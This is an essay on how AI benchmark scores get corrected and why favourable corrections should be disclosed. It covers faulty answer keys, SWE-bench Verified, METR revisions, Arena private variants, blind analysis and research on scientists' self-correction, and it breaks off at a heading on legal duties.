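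The key was wrong on another question in the same test, about preventing the return of rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen models lost a point for giving the current rule, and eight gained one for giving the old rule. Finding out which key needed changing required checking the current guideline, not counting the models on each side.

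Shared errors are common. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the pairings. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. When all eight agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time in three tests and 79% of the time in a harder one. Both papers score answers against the existing keys, so faulty keys may account for some of the apparent errors.

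A blind audit reduces the risk that the auditor will follow the majority of models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions, mostly ones that strong models had disagreed on or that all 12 tested models had missed. It saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before judging the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined the 136 flagged questions, and 125 remained flagged. Removing those 125 raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. However, the auditor is a language model and could share the tested models' misconceptions. The paper releases the flagged questions for doctors to check.

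Searching mainly among questions that models fail also makes corrections one-sided. It finds keys that mark correct answers wrong but misses those that give points for wrong answers, such as the old rheumatic fever key. The medical audit did include 60 questions that every model had "solved", and none was flagged. With a sample that small, the true error rate among such questions could still be about 5%.

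### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks have problems that a corrected answer key cannot fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a human-checked version of an older benchmark, and developers soon used it routinely in their launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

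The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the tasks. *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its announcement, reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that wrote correct code but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required might score no higher than about 84%.

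OpenAI could have repaired those tests and published a new version, but it had also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Correcting the tests can't undo that exposure. It was therefore reasonable to stop using the benchmark for new claims, although its old scores remain part of the record.

Other evaluators still publish results on SWE-bench Verified, and these need careful labels. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* marks the benchmark as "Flawed", uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, and notes a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026. An Epoch AI score from before the upgrade is not directly comparable with a later one, or with a developer's score on all 500 tasks. The benchmark's own team avoids differences in harness by running models from different developers with the same simple agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

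### METR's revised time horizons

A new version can change an estimate of AI progress even when it contains few outright corrections. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

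The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Progress since 2023 therefore looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it is measuring a slightly different quantity. None of the models had changed, but a reader comparing January's doubling time with the previous one could easily have mistaken the revision for an acceleration.

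METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting changed only the scoring rule, and the corrected horizons kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1". METR lists the correction in a dated log on its results page, so a careful reader can find it. But if one person copied a model's "1.1" horizon in February and another copied it in April, they could have different figures under the same name. A new version number for the analysis, such as 1.1.1, would have prevented this.

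Analysis choices affect results even when the tasks are fixed. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. The trend is less sensitive to such choices. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

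### Rescoring, freezing or showing both

When evaluators change a benchmark, they can rescore every model, freeze the old table and start a new one, or show both versions together.

| Policy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore every model | One current table with a fair comparison | Reruns cost money, and some old models are no longer available |
| Freeze the old table | Readers can check what earlier claims relied on | Known errors remain in it |
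| Show both | Readers can see the effect of the revision | People may compare scores across versions |

*AusClinBench* combines rescoring with a detailed release history. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about rules on topics such as subsidised medicines, billing and vaccination, and tested 28 models between July and October 2026. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the relevant rule provided.

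Epstein adds each new model to the table without replacing its predecessor, so Claude Fable 5 (82.2%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (83.9%) have separate rows. If a single "Claude Fable" row showed only the newer score, a clinic whose software still used Fable 5 could not look up its result. Three models that Epstein tested in October through a different service appear in a separate block, because their prompts and settings may have differed.

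The release history also states which scores are comparable. Releases 1.1 and 1.2 changed how some questions were scored, while 1.3 and 1.4 only added models. A score is comparable with others from the same release, or from a later one that only added models. Readers need to be told this because they cannot tell from the version numbers alone that scores from 1.3 and 1.4 are comparable but scores from 1.1 and 1.2 are not. It would be simpler to raise the first number whenever new scores stop being comparable with old ones.

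For release 1.2, Epstein turned nine free-text questions into multiple-choice ones, because exact matching had rejected correct answers that were worded differently. He reran every model on them, and scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the rise came from fairer marking and some because recognising an answer in a list is easier, but it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed. Epstein could have measured this by asking the questions in both formats and having a person grade the free-text answers.

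Release 1.4.1 corrected the answer key for the rheumatic fever question. Epstein regraded the stored unaided answers, which moved every model's score up or down by 0.7 points. But in the other condition the models had received the outdated 2017 text, so regrading those answers would have been meaningless. He marked them as unmeasured until somebody reruns the question.

Revisions can also overturn a benchmark's main finding. In July, the leading model's whole confidence interval lay below the pass mark, and Epstein concluded that frontier models measurably failed. By release 1.4.1, the leading model was GPT-6 Astra Pro, which scored 92.7% with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein discloses that he had raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, but the interval includes both marks, so the result is inconclusive under either. He states that the first finding no longer stands.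 It may still have been correct for the models tested in July, because a better model, new question formats and a corrected key were all introduced after that.

For claims about current models, accuracy should take priority over keeping scores comparable over time, which is the usual reason for freezing a benchmark. That reason is persuasive when the errors are few and affect all models alike, but much weaker when they limit how high a score can go, as on the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Such errors lower strong models' scores more than weak models', so progress seems to slow near the limit. Evaluators can keep the old table online with a clear label, as Epoch AI does, for anyone who needs to check an earlier claim.

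To plot a trend across two versions of a benchmark, evaluators need models that they have run on both. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness. No single conversion factor would work for the remaining scores, because the changes in the re-estimated scores ranged from a fall of 57% to a rise of 55%. For its long-run trend, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and marked them in a different colour on its chart.

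## Why a correction that favours the claim must also be disclosed

Evaluators have an obvious reason to publish a correction that overturns their claim, since readers may otherwise act on a false result. The reason is less obvious when the correction strengthens the claim.

Suppose evaluators give 1,000 tasks to models C and D. C solves 620 and D solves 580, so the evaluators report that C leads by 4 points, with the caveat that the 95% interval, from −0.3 to 8.3, includes zero. A month later they examine C's failures and find a bug in the parser, which extracts the final answer from each reply. It had rejected ten of C's correct answers because of an extra bracket. They fix the parser and regrade C's answers. C's lead is now 5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.3. The evaluators update the numbers on their web page and delete the caveat without disclosing the correction.

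An undisclosed revision is a change to a published claim or its evidence that the authors do not tell readers about. Journals make such changes too. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) lists 131 articles that publishers had altered without a notice. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) adds 32 more, eight of which had changes to their content, such as figures, data or text. People found most of these cases by noticing a mismatch between two versions of an article, so nobody knows how common the practice is.

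### The argument for disclosure

The case for telling readers about a favourable correction has three premises:

1. Readers judge a result partly by how its authors reached it.
2. A rerun after an error gives the authors a further chance to choose.
3. If the authors replace the number silently, readers learn about neither the error nor the choice.

If a correction that favours the claim is not disclosed, readers will trust the new number as if it came from a single planned measurement, which is more trust than it deserves. The argument for disclosure also assumes that authors should not knowingly leave readers with that impression. Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, a speech to graduating students, described this duty as giving "all of the information to help others to judge the value of your contribution".

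Few researchers would dispute the first premise, which is also the reason for separating confirmatory from exploratory analysis. An error is itself informative, because a harness with one bug may well have others. The third premise is almost a plain fact, although some readers will have saved the old number and will now have two figures and no explanation.

The second premise is the most open to doubt, because the repair itself involved no choice by the evaluators of C and D. The answers were correct and the parser was wrong. But the evaluators did choose to look for bugs after a disappointing result, to look among C's failures, and to stop when the lead became significant. If C had led by 9 points at the start, they might never have opened the logs.

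### How one-sided checking raises scores

Suppose a model's true score is 60. There is a 20% chance that a bug lowers the measured score by 10 points, a 20% chance that a bug raises it by 10 points, and a 60% chance that there is no bug. Any researcher who looks for a bug finds and fixes it.

| Bug | Probability | No checks | Checks after low scores only | Checks after every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
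| Lowers the score | 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| None | 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Raises the score | 0.2 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| **Average published score** | | **60** | **62** | **60** |

Researchers who check only low scores publish the right number 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those who never check. But their average is 2 points too high, even though each correction is sound, because they never check the inflated scores of 70.

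More generally, let T be the true score, q the probability of a bug in each direction and d its size. Let c_low be the chance that researchers find a bug that lowered the score, and c_high the chance that they find one that raised it. Then

average published score = T + q × d × (c_low − c_high)

In the example, this is 60 + 0.2 × 10 × (1 − 0) = 62. The bias disappears whenever the two chances are equal, even if both are low. Researchers who check without knowing the score and find half of all bugs still publish a wrong number one time in five, but the numbers they publish average 60.

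Bugs in AI evaluations may not be equally likely to raise and lower scores. An overly strict parser, for example, only lowers them. Consider a model with a true score of 60, where the probability is 0.3 for a bug that lowers the score by 10 points and 0.1 for one that raises it by 10. The average reported score is 58 with no checks and 61 with checks only for bugs that lower it. One-sided checking then brings the average closer to the truth, though it overshoots. Checking for both kinds of bug gives an average of 60 whether or not they are equally likely.

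Comparisons are more vulnerable to selective checking. A developer that investigates only its own model's low scores and a rival's high ones will report an average of 62 for itself and 58 for the rival, a 4-point lead even though the two models are equally good. This can happen without dishonesty. The CORE-Bench team, for example, hand-checked the grades of only its best-scoring entry, but it disclosed this.

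A record of corrections lets outsiders detect the bias, though disclosure does not remove it. If bugs were equally likely in both directions and evaluators checked evenly, ten corrections in a row would all favour the claim only about one time in 1,000. Readers can notice such a run only if evaluators report their favourable corrections.

### Measurements after Millikan

Feynman's best-known example of one-sided checking is the measurement of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan measured it by watching charged oil drops fall and got a value slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, the values later physicists published rose in small steps. They searched for a reason a number might be wrong when it was far above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when it was closer to his.

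The published values only partly support this story. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects those its author could obtain.

| Year | Experimenter | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 |
| Modern value | | 1.6022 |

The values rise in steps, but over only about three years, and the later experimenters in this table used X-rays instead of oil drops. By SciPython's count, only two experiments with other methods seem tied to Millikan's low value, and one of those has an error bar that includes the modern figure. Published values also cannot show what physicists did with results they threw away, and Feynman gave no source for that part of his account.

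Millikan's own notebooks are better evidence of selection. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Millikan claimed to have reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but had left some out. He had good reasons for some omissions, such as faulty equipment, but he excluded a few drops because their charges were too far from the value he expected.

Jeng also describes a case closer to that of the evaluators of C and D. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may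 have fixed the systematic errors that raised their result and left alone those that lowered it. This is speculation, but it would explain how careful physicists got a value about half the correct one.

Some physicists doubt that such bias is common. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) looks at historical plots in which the accepted values of physical quantities jump. The jumps coincide with large gains in accuracy, which suggests new measuring techniques, so the plots are not clear evidence of bias.

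### Debugging without seeing the score

Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes a habit in his own field. Physicists often finish an analysis by comparing the result with accepted theory, looking for a bug if the two disagree, probably finding one, and fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow says they should instead stop when they believe they have dealt with all the substantial errors, whatever the result.

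Blind analysis enforces this by hiding the result until the debugging is over. In a case Jeng describes, William Fairbank's group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge on small metal spheres, close to the thirds expected from free quarks, which other experimenters had failed to find. Turning the raw data into charges took many corrections, so the group repeated the calculations blind. The charges then came out at 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory. The group published no further results on free quarks, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016).

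An AI evaluator can borrow much of this. A colleague replaces the models' names with codes and withholds the total scores. The people debugging then read the same number of randomly chosen runs for each model, half of them passes and half failures, so that they catch undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. They apply each fix to every model and record when they have finished. The colleague reveals the scores only after that.

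The blinding will be imperfect, since people who work with language models can often recognise one by its style. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors, and some faults in an AI test are visible only in the totals. If a model scores far below its usual level, for example, the setup is probably at fault, and the evaluators should investigate.

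For an analysis to be fully blind, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires a collaboration to accept the revealed result, even if it is surprising, without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* allows an exception when people would think the researchers stupid not to make a change, for instance if every sign of dark matter had appeared at midnight on the first Saturday of the month. Evaluators who use this exception should publish the results from both before and after the change, because they knew the score when they made it.

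### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also get extra chances before any score is public. The voting site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) lets developers test unreleased models under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers collected votes and replies from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4 launched, or 43 including those on the site's image leaderboard, compared with 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate their origin.

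The public saw only the score of the variant Meta chose. A reader who learned that this variant was the best of 27 attempts would reasonably think less of its second place.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The model came from Cohere, a developer that also competes on the site. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

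LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the better of two scores benefits from noise. LMArena is more convincing on other points. It had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer could submit several variants if the site had capacity.

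The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In the body of the paper, a simulation of 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. On the site's scale, that corresponds to winning about 57% of votes against an equal model. A summary box in the same version gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena had criticised the 100-point figure, so the researchers probably revised the body and overlooked the box. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

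The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about how much the variants' scores differ. Picking the highest of 20 variants' scores gains 50 points if their standard deviation is about 27 points, and picking the highest of 50 gains 11 points if it is about 5. The intervals for the identical copies suggest noise of about 11 points, enough for the best of 27 equally good variants to gain about 21 points by luck. A larger spread would mean that some variants really were better, and LMArena is right that choosing a better model is a legitimate use of a test.

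*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that LMArena forbid developers to withdraw scores, publish the results of all variants and limit their number. LMArena (2025) adopted a milder rule that May. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would mark the chosen model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the number tested.

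Fresh votes are a good remedy for the inflated score, though they work gradually if the old votes stay in the average. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point excess to about 7. Fresh votes don't supply the missing history, but a single line stating the number of variants would.

### Three objections

A corrected number that favours the claim is often more accurate, and the authors should publish it. Disclosure only requires them to keep the old number visible and explain the change. People who relied on the old number need to know about the change, including anyone who used it to check their own test. Readers also cannot tell a sound silent revision from a bad one. Aquarius and colleagues found three articles in which the publisher Elsevier had replaced an image without a notice. All three were retracted, but only 4 to 12 months after somebody had noticed the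 replacement. These papers had already attracted suspicion, so they do not show that most silently revised papers have more serious problems.

A second worry is that notices about every small repair would bury the important ones. René Aquarius, quoted by Radboud University, takes the strict view that journals should disclose even a misplaced comma, with the date and the reason. This is practical for a log but not for notices that people are expected to read. A log also helps because important changes can look trivial. The publisher MDPI, for example, quietly moved 16 articles out of special issues whose editors had co-written them. No finding changed, but the move lowered the share of papers by editors, which a major directory of journals caps at 25%. MDPI denied that removing an article from a special issue's web page counts as a stealth correction.

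Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that a busy site can keep such a log. On September 30, 2026, it announced a new formula for measuring how well agents respond to users' corrections, and explained that the old one had given the newest models no credit for needing fewer corrections. Arena disclosed this revision even though it favoured the strongest models. Other entries are too brief. The one for July 12 states that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now include only votes from July 1 onwards, but doesn't give the reason or the old scores.

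Researchers may also fear, with some reason, that critics will treat an honest correction as a confession. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* notes that the public often associates retraction with fraud, and suggests a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", for authors who come forward. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that people hide errors because science treats them as catastrophes, whereas programmers routinely publish patches. These are good reasons to make notices neutral and routine, but weak reasons to stay silent about a favourable correction, which is the least embarrassing kind to announce. A silent change, if critics find it, also gives them a better argument than a disclosed one would. Aquarius said in Retraction Watch's *'Stealth corrections'* (2024) that such a change had upset him because critical readers need to "know what has happened".

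### A threshold for notices

The rule for when to publish a notice should not depend on which side a change helps. Evaluators can ask whether they would expect a notice from a rival who had made the same change in the opposite direction. A workable rule has three levels:

| Change | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Any change | An entry in a public log, with the date and reason |
| A published figure changes | Also a dated line beside the figure, with the old and new values |
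| The headline, a ranking or the support for a claim changes, or the evaluators change the model, tasks, exclusions or primary outcome | Also a full correction notice |

A misspelt word in the report needs only the log entry. A typo that changed a score from 62% to 26%, or named the wrong version of a model, belongs in one of the higher levels because a reader could have acted on it.

A parser fix that changes a score by one point always needs the dated line, but whether it also needs a full notice depends on the claim. If C had led D by 20 points, one more point would change nothing that readers care about. Here, the point moved the lower end of the interval from −0.3 to 0.7 and made an inconclusive lead significant, so the evaluators owe readers a full notice. In it, they would also have to state which answers they had regraded, and they had rerun the grading only for C. If the parser had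 also rejected ten of D's correct answers, the lead would return to 4 points and the interval would again include zero.

A changed primary outcome needs a full notice even if every number in the report is correct. Suppose the registered primary outcome for C and D was the number of tasks solved at the first attempt, and the evaluators later change the headline result to tasks solved within three attempts, where C's lead is larger. Both figures may be accurate, but the evaluators chose the second after seeing the results. The notice should give both outcomes, identify the one in the plan and label the other exploratory.

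## What researchers gain and lose by correcting themselves

Suppose the evaluators of models A and B had kept their logs private, and one of them came across the second model's name while tidying old files, where no outsider could have found it. If the team withdrew the claim that A outperforms B, they would lose a week of work and a headline that people still quote. If they said nothing, the claim would probably stand.

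### Errors that only the authors can find

The evaluators told readers that model A had produced the answers, and now know that it had not. Honesty is a reason to publish a correction notice even if nobody else would discover the error. Readers who cannot see the logs depend on the evaluators more than readers who can.

People may also have acted on the result, for instance by choosing model A over model B. Protecting such decisions matters just as much when only the researchers know about the error. It matters less once people stop using the result, for example because nobody runs the model any more.

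A legal duty to correct published results would cover even an error that only the evaluator knows about, but a regulator could not enforce it without learning of the error. Most evaluators have no such duty.

Reputation is different because it depends on what other people know. Let p be the chance that somebody else exposes the error, D the damage to the team's reputation if that happens, and C the damage if the team announces the error itself. Announcing it is better for the team's reputation when

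C < p × D

Suppose a team finds an error in its published results. If exposure by someone else would do 10 units of damage and an announcement would do 2, the team gains by announcing the error only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If nobody else would ever find the error, the team gains only if readers think better of the team for admitting it.

The benefit to readers changes in the opposite direction. Suppose the error would do harm H if it stayed uncorrected, and that an outsider's correction would prevent the harm as well as the team's own. The team's notice then prevents, on average,

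(1 − p) × H

This is largest when p is zero. Concern for reputation is therefore weakest for the errors that only the authors can correct.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project collected 13 statements from psychologists who no longer trusted one of their own published findings. In one, published in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Christopher Chabris discusses his 1992 study of how chess masters recognise positions. He and his co-author had tried several rules for removing outlying trials and picked an uncommon one that gave results consistent with their hypothesis. Readers of the 1992 article could not have known about the other rules.

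Researchers can raise p by publishing their data or, for an AI evaluation, its logs. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine did this with the data from a study of testosterone and women's preferences for make-up. A colleague who wanted to use the data in a workshop questioned their statistical model. Over a couple of days they worked out that the main effect was no longer significant under a better model, and they immediately asked the journal to retract the article.

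### Citations after a retraction

Citations provide the best evidence of how an error harms the researchers who made it. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by authors who later had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by other researchers. After the retraction, the authors' earlier papers received on average 6.9% fewer citations a year than the matched papers. Authors who had reported the error themselves saw no such loss.

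If self-reporting causes this difference, C is close to zero, at least as measured in citations, and correcting an error is worthwhile whenever there is any real chance of exposure. But authors who report themselves have usually made honest mistakes, whereas many other retractions involve misconduct, so readers may be responding to the misconduct rather than to who reported the problem.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, separated honest mistakes from misconduct among biomedical faculty in the United States. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted articles fell by about 10% relative to those of comparable scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than less prominent ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but there was no evidence of such a difference for honest mistakes. Honest mistakes may still reduce citations,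 since this comparison is only between eminent and less eminent scientists. The results suggest that readers take the reason for a retraction into account, so a notice should state the reason clearly.

Both studies cover retractions, the most serious kind of notice, and measure only citations. A researcher whose citations don't fall might still lose a grant or a job offer.

### How scientists judge an admission

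*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) used a randomised experiment to test how admitting an error affects a scientist's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and published the failure. Some participants imagined the finding was their own, and others imagined it was another scientist's. In half of the scenarios, the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other half, the scientist still believed in the effect.

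Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation on 15 items, such as whether people would suspect questionable research practices. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more damage.

| | Overall damage after admitting | Overall damage after not admitting | Suspicion of other work after admitting | Suspicion of other work after not admitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
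| Judging another scientist | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| Predicting how others would judge oneself | 2.85 | 2.90 | 3.04 | 2.86 |

Participants judged another scientist less harshly after an admission, by about half a standard deviation overall. When they imagined themselves in the same position, they expected an admission to make almost no difference overall and to make colleagues slightly more suspicious of their other work. In the whole sample, the admission explained only about 2% of the variation in overall damage. (The published table gives 0.20, but this must be a misplaced decimal point, because the interval beside it runs from 0.002 to 0.056.)

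Fetterman and Sassenberg also conclude that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed replication, since participants expected more damage to themselves (2.87) than they reported for others (2.24). But participants who imagined their own finding predicted what "other scientists would" think, while the rest stated what "I would" think. People may simply consider themselves fairer than their colleagues, in which case the expected damage could be realistic.

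*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also cites evidence that the fear may be justified. In one survey, Americans thought less of an imagined researcher after somebody else failed to replicate an interesting result the researcher had published. This is evidence about D, the damage from exposure, so it gives researchers a reason to avoid errors but isn't evidence against admitting them.

For the evaluators with the private logs, the main limitation of Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment is that everyone in the scenario already knew about the failed replication, so the scientist could only accept the evidence or resist it. The evaluators are choosing between an admission and silence, which the experiment did not compare.

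### Doubts that stay private

The Loss-of-Confidence Project also ran an anonymous survey, which gives some idea of how often researchers keep doubts about their own findings private. Of 316 respondents, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were unsure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible. The most common cause, in 52% of cases, was a questionable research practice of their own, such as selective reporting. Only 17% of the cases were on the public record, usually in a place with no direct link to the original article, such as a conference talk or a later paper.

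The organisers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, many of them for people interested in research methods, so the 44% may not hold for scientists in general. Other scientists could well stay silent more often, because these respondents were probably more willing than most to discuss errors.

| Reason for not making the doubt public | Share of respondents with a private doubt |
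|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable venue | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Worry about other people's opinions ranked last among the reasons respondents gave for not correcting their results, although they may have been reluctant to admit to it. Most were unsure, and an expression of concern would suit such cases. It is fair not to spend months reanalysing a result that has received little attention, but adding a short note beside it takes minutes.

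Harsh treatment of researchers who come forward could discourage others from doing so. Rebecca Willén, who submitted one of the 13 statements, has argued that retracting articles because of questionable practices could deter researchers from being honest about them. Readers might also assume that unretracted articles are free of such practices. She proposes that researchers add a statement to every article disclosing what they left out, which would add information to the record without removing any. Her proposal seems right for undisclosed analyses that leave a finding uncertain, but not for errors that remove all support for it.

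### Pressures on AI evaluators

These studies mostly examined academics, whose names stay attached to their papers for decades. None examined AI developers, which have different incentives. A score in a launch announcement is most valuable in the first weeks, when customers and journalists compare the new model with its rivals. By the time somebody finds an error, the company may already have most of the benefit, and a correction would draw attention to a claim that readers had begun to forget. A developer that sells to the same customers every year has a reputation to protect, but the effect of a corrected benchmark score on that reputation is unknown.

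Many AI results first appear as posts on a company's website or on social media. Journal editors have a procedure for handling complaints about articles, but a critic of a post has to persuade the people who wrote it. They can also delete the post without explanation, as happened with the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

Providers also retire models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July. Evaluators who found a harness fault in August could not have rerun the model. An honest notice would have had to withdraw the old score without replacing it, which is harder to publish than a correction with a better score.

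Academic AI researchers are under pressure too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the race to publish new benchmark records before conference deadlines leads some researchers to take shortcuts or make errors. Reviewers then have only a few weeks to look for problems. Most machine-learning researchers prefer conferences to journals, and the largest conferences have no permanent editorial board that can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction. These conferences leave that decision to authors, who rarely withdraw an accepted paper even after acknowledging a mistake. Conferences could publish errata and mark retracted papers, as the ACL Anthology does.

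### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit papers that challenge earlier work, including their own, and the researchers being criticised would take part in the review. Reviewers would reject quibbles and give more weight to critiques of influential work. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, much as a journal links an erratum.

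The proposal covers results that can't be reproduced, and also reproducible results from which many people drew too broad a conclusion. For example, several well-known papers claimed that AI models trained on the output of earlier models would rapidly get worse. Later researchers, some of whom also wrote the proposal, showed that this depended on discarding all the original human data at each step. With a more realistic mixture of old and new data, the models hardly deteriorated.

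Critics can already publish elsewhere, but few people may notice. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has about 2% as many citations as the paper it discusses. Another researcher found that a paper on a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned competing method, but he described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotes and personal experience. Several of the refutations they cite are their own, so they would benefit from the track.

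Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections. One is that main conference tracks already accept important critiques. For example, a 2021 paper questioning progress in deep reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, won an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work or connected to its authors. The award-winning paper also came late, when some of the papers it re-examined were six years old.

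Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed standards and the criticised authors' right to respond should filter out many of these, but reviewers would still spend time reviewing them.

Refutations can also be wrong. Researchers who had reported that a defence against manipulated images was not robust later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Such mistakes are a good reason to review refutations carefully, but they hardly count against the track, because without it researchers would publish the same mistaken refutations as blog posts, with no review.

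The main attraction for self-correction is that authors could earn a publication by refuting their own paper, which would lower C or even turn it into a gain. The Machine Learning Retrospectives workshops of 2020 set a precedent by inviting authors to correct mistakes in their earlier papers. But the requirement that critiques be significant would exclude most corrections to a single score, which need only a notice on the original page.

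### What NeurIPS has done since

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 as a community experiment, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference in Sydney. The organisers acknowledge that the field's usual emphasis on novelty gives researchers little reward for checking old results, and they state that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

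The track is an experiment with a fairly narrow scope. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that the journal TMLR first accept a study, which then appears in the journal's proceedings instead of the conference's. Submissions may concern papers published in top conferences and journals since 2025, so a score that a company announced only in a launch post seems to be ineligible.

The renamed Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS is more useful for AI evaluations. NeurIPS invites audits and reproductions of earlier evaluations, as well as negative results, and publishes accepted papers in the main proceedings. It requires negative results to bring new insights and have thorough empirical support.

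Neither call for papers provides for linking a criticised paper to its critique, although Schaeffer and colleagues considered such links one of the main reasons for a separate track. An annual conference is also slow. The 2026 deadline for the evaluations track was May 6, so anyone who found an error in a score for Claude Fable 5, released that June, would have had to wait for the 2027 conference.

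### Legal duties in California and the European Union

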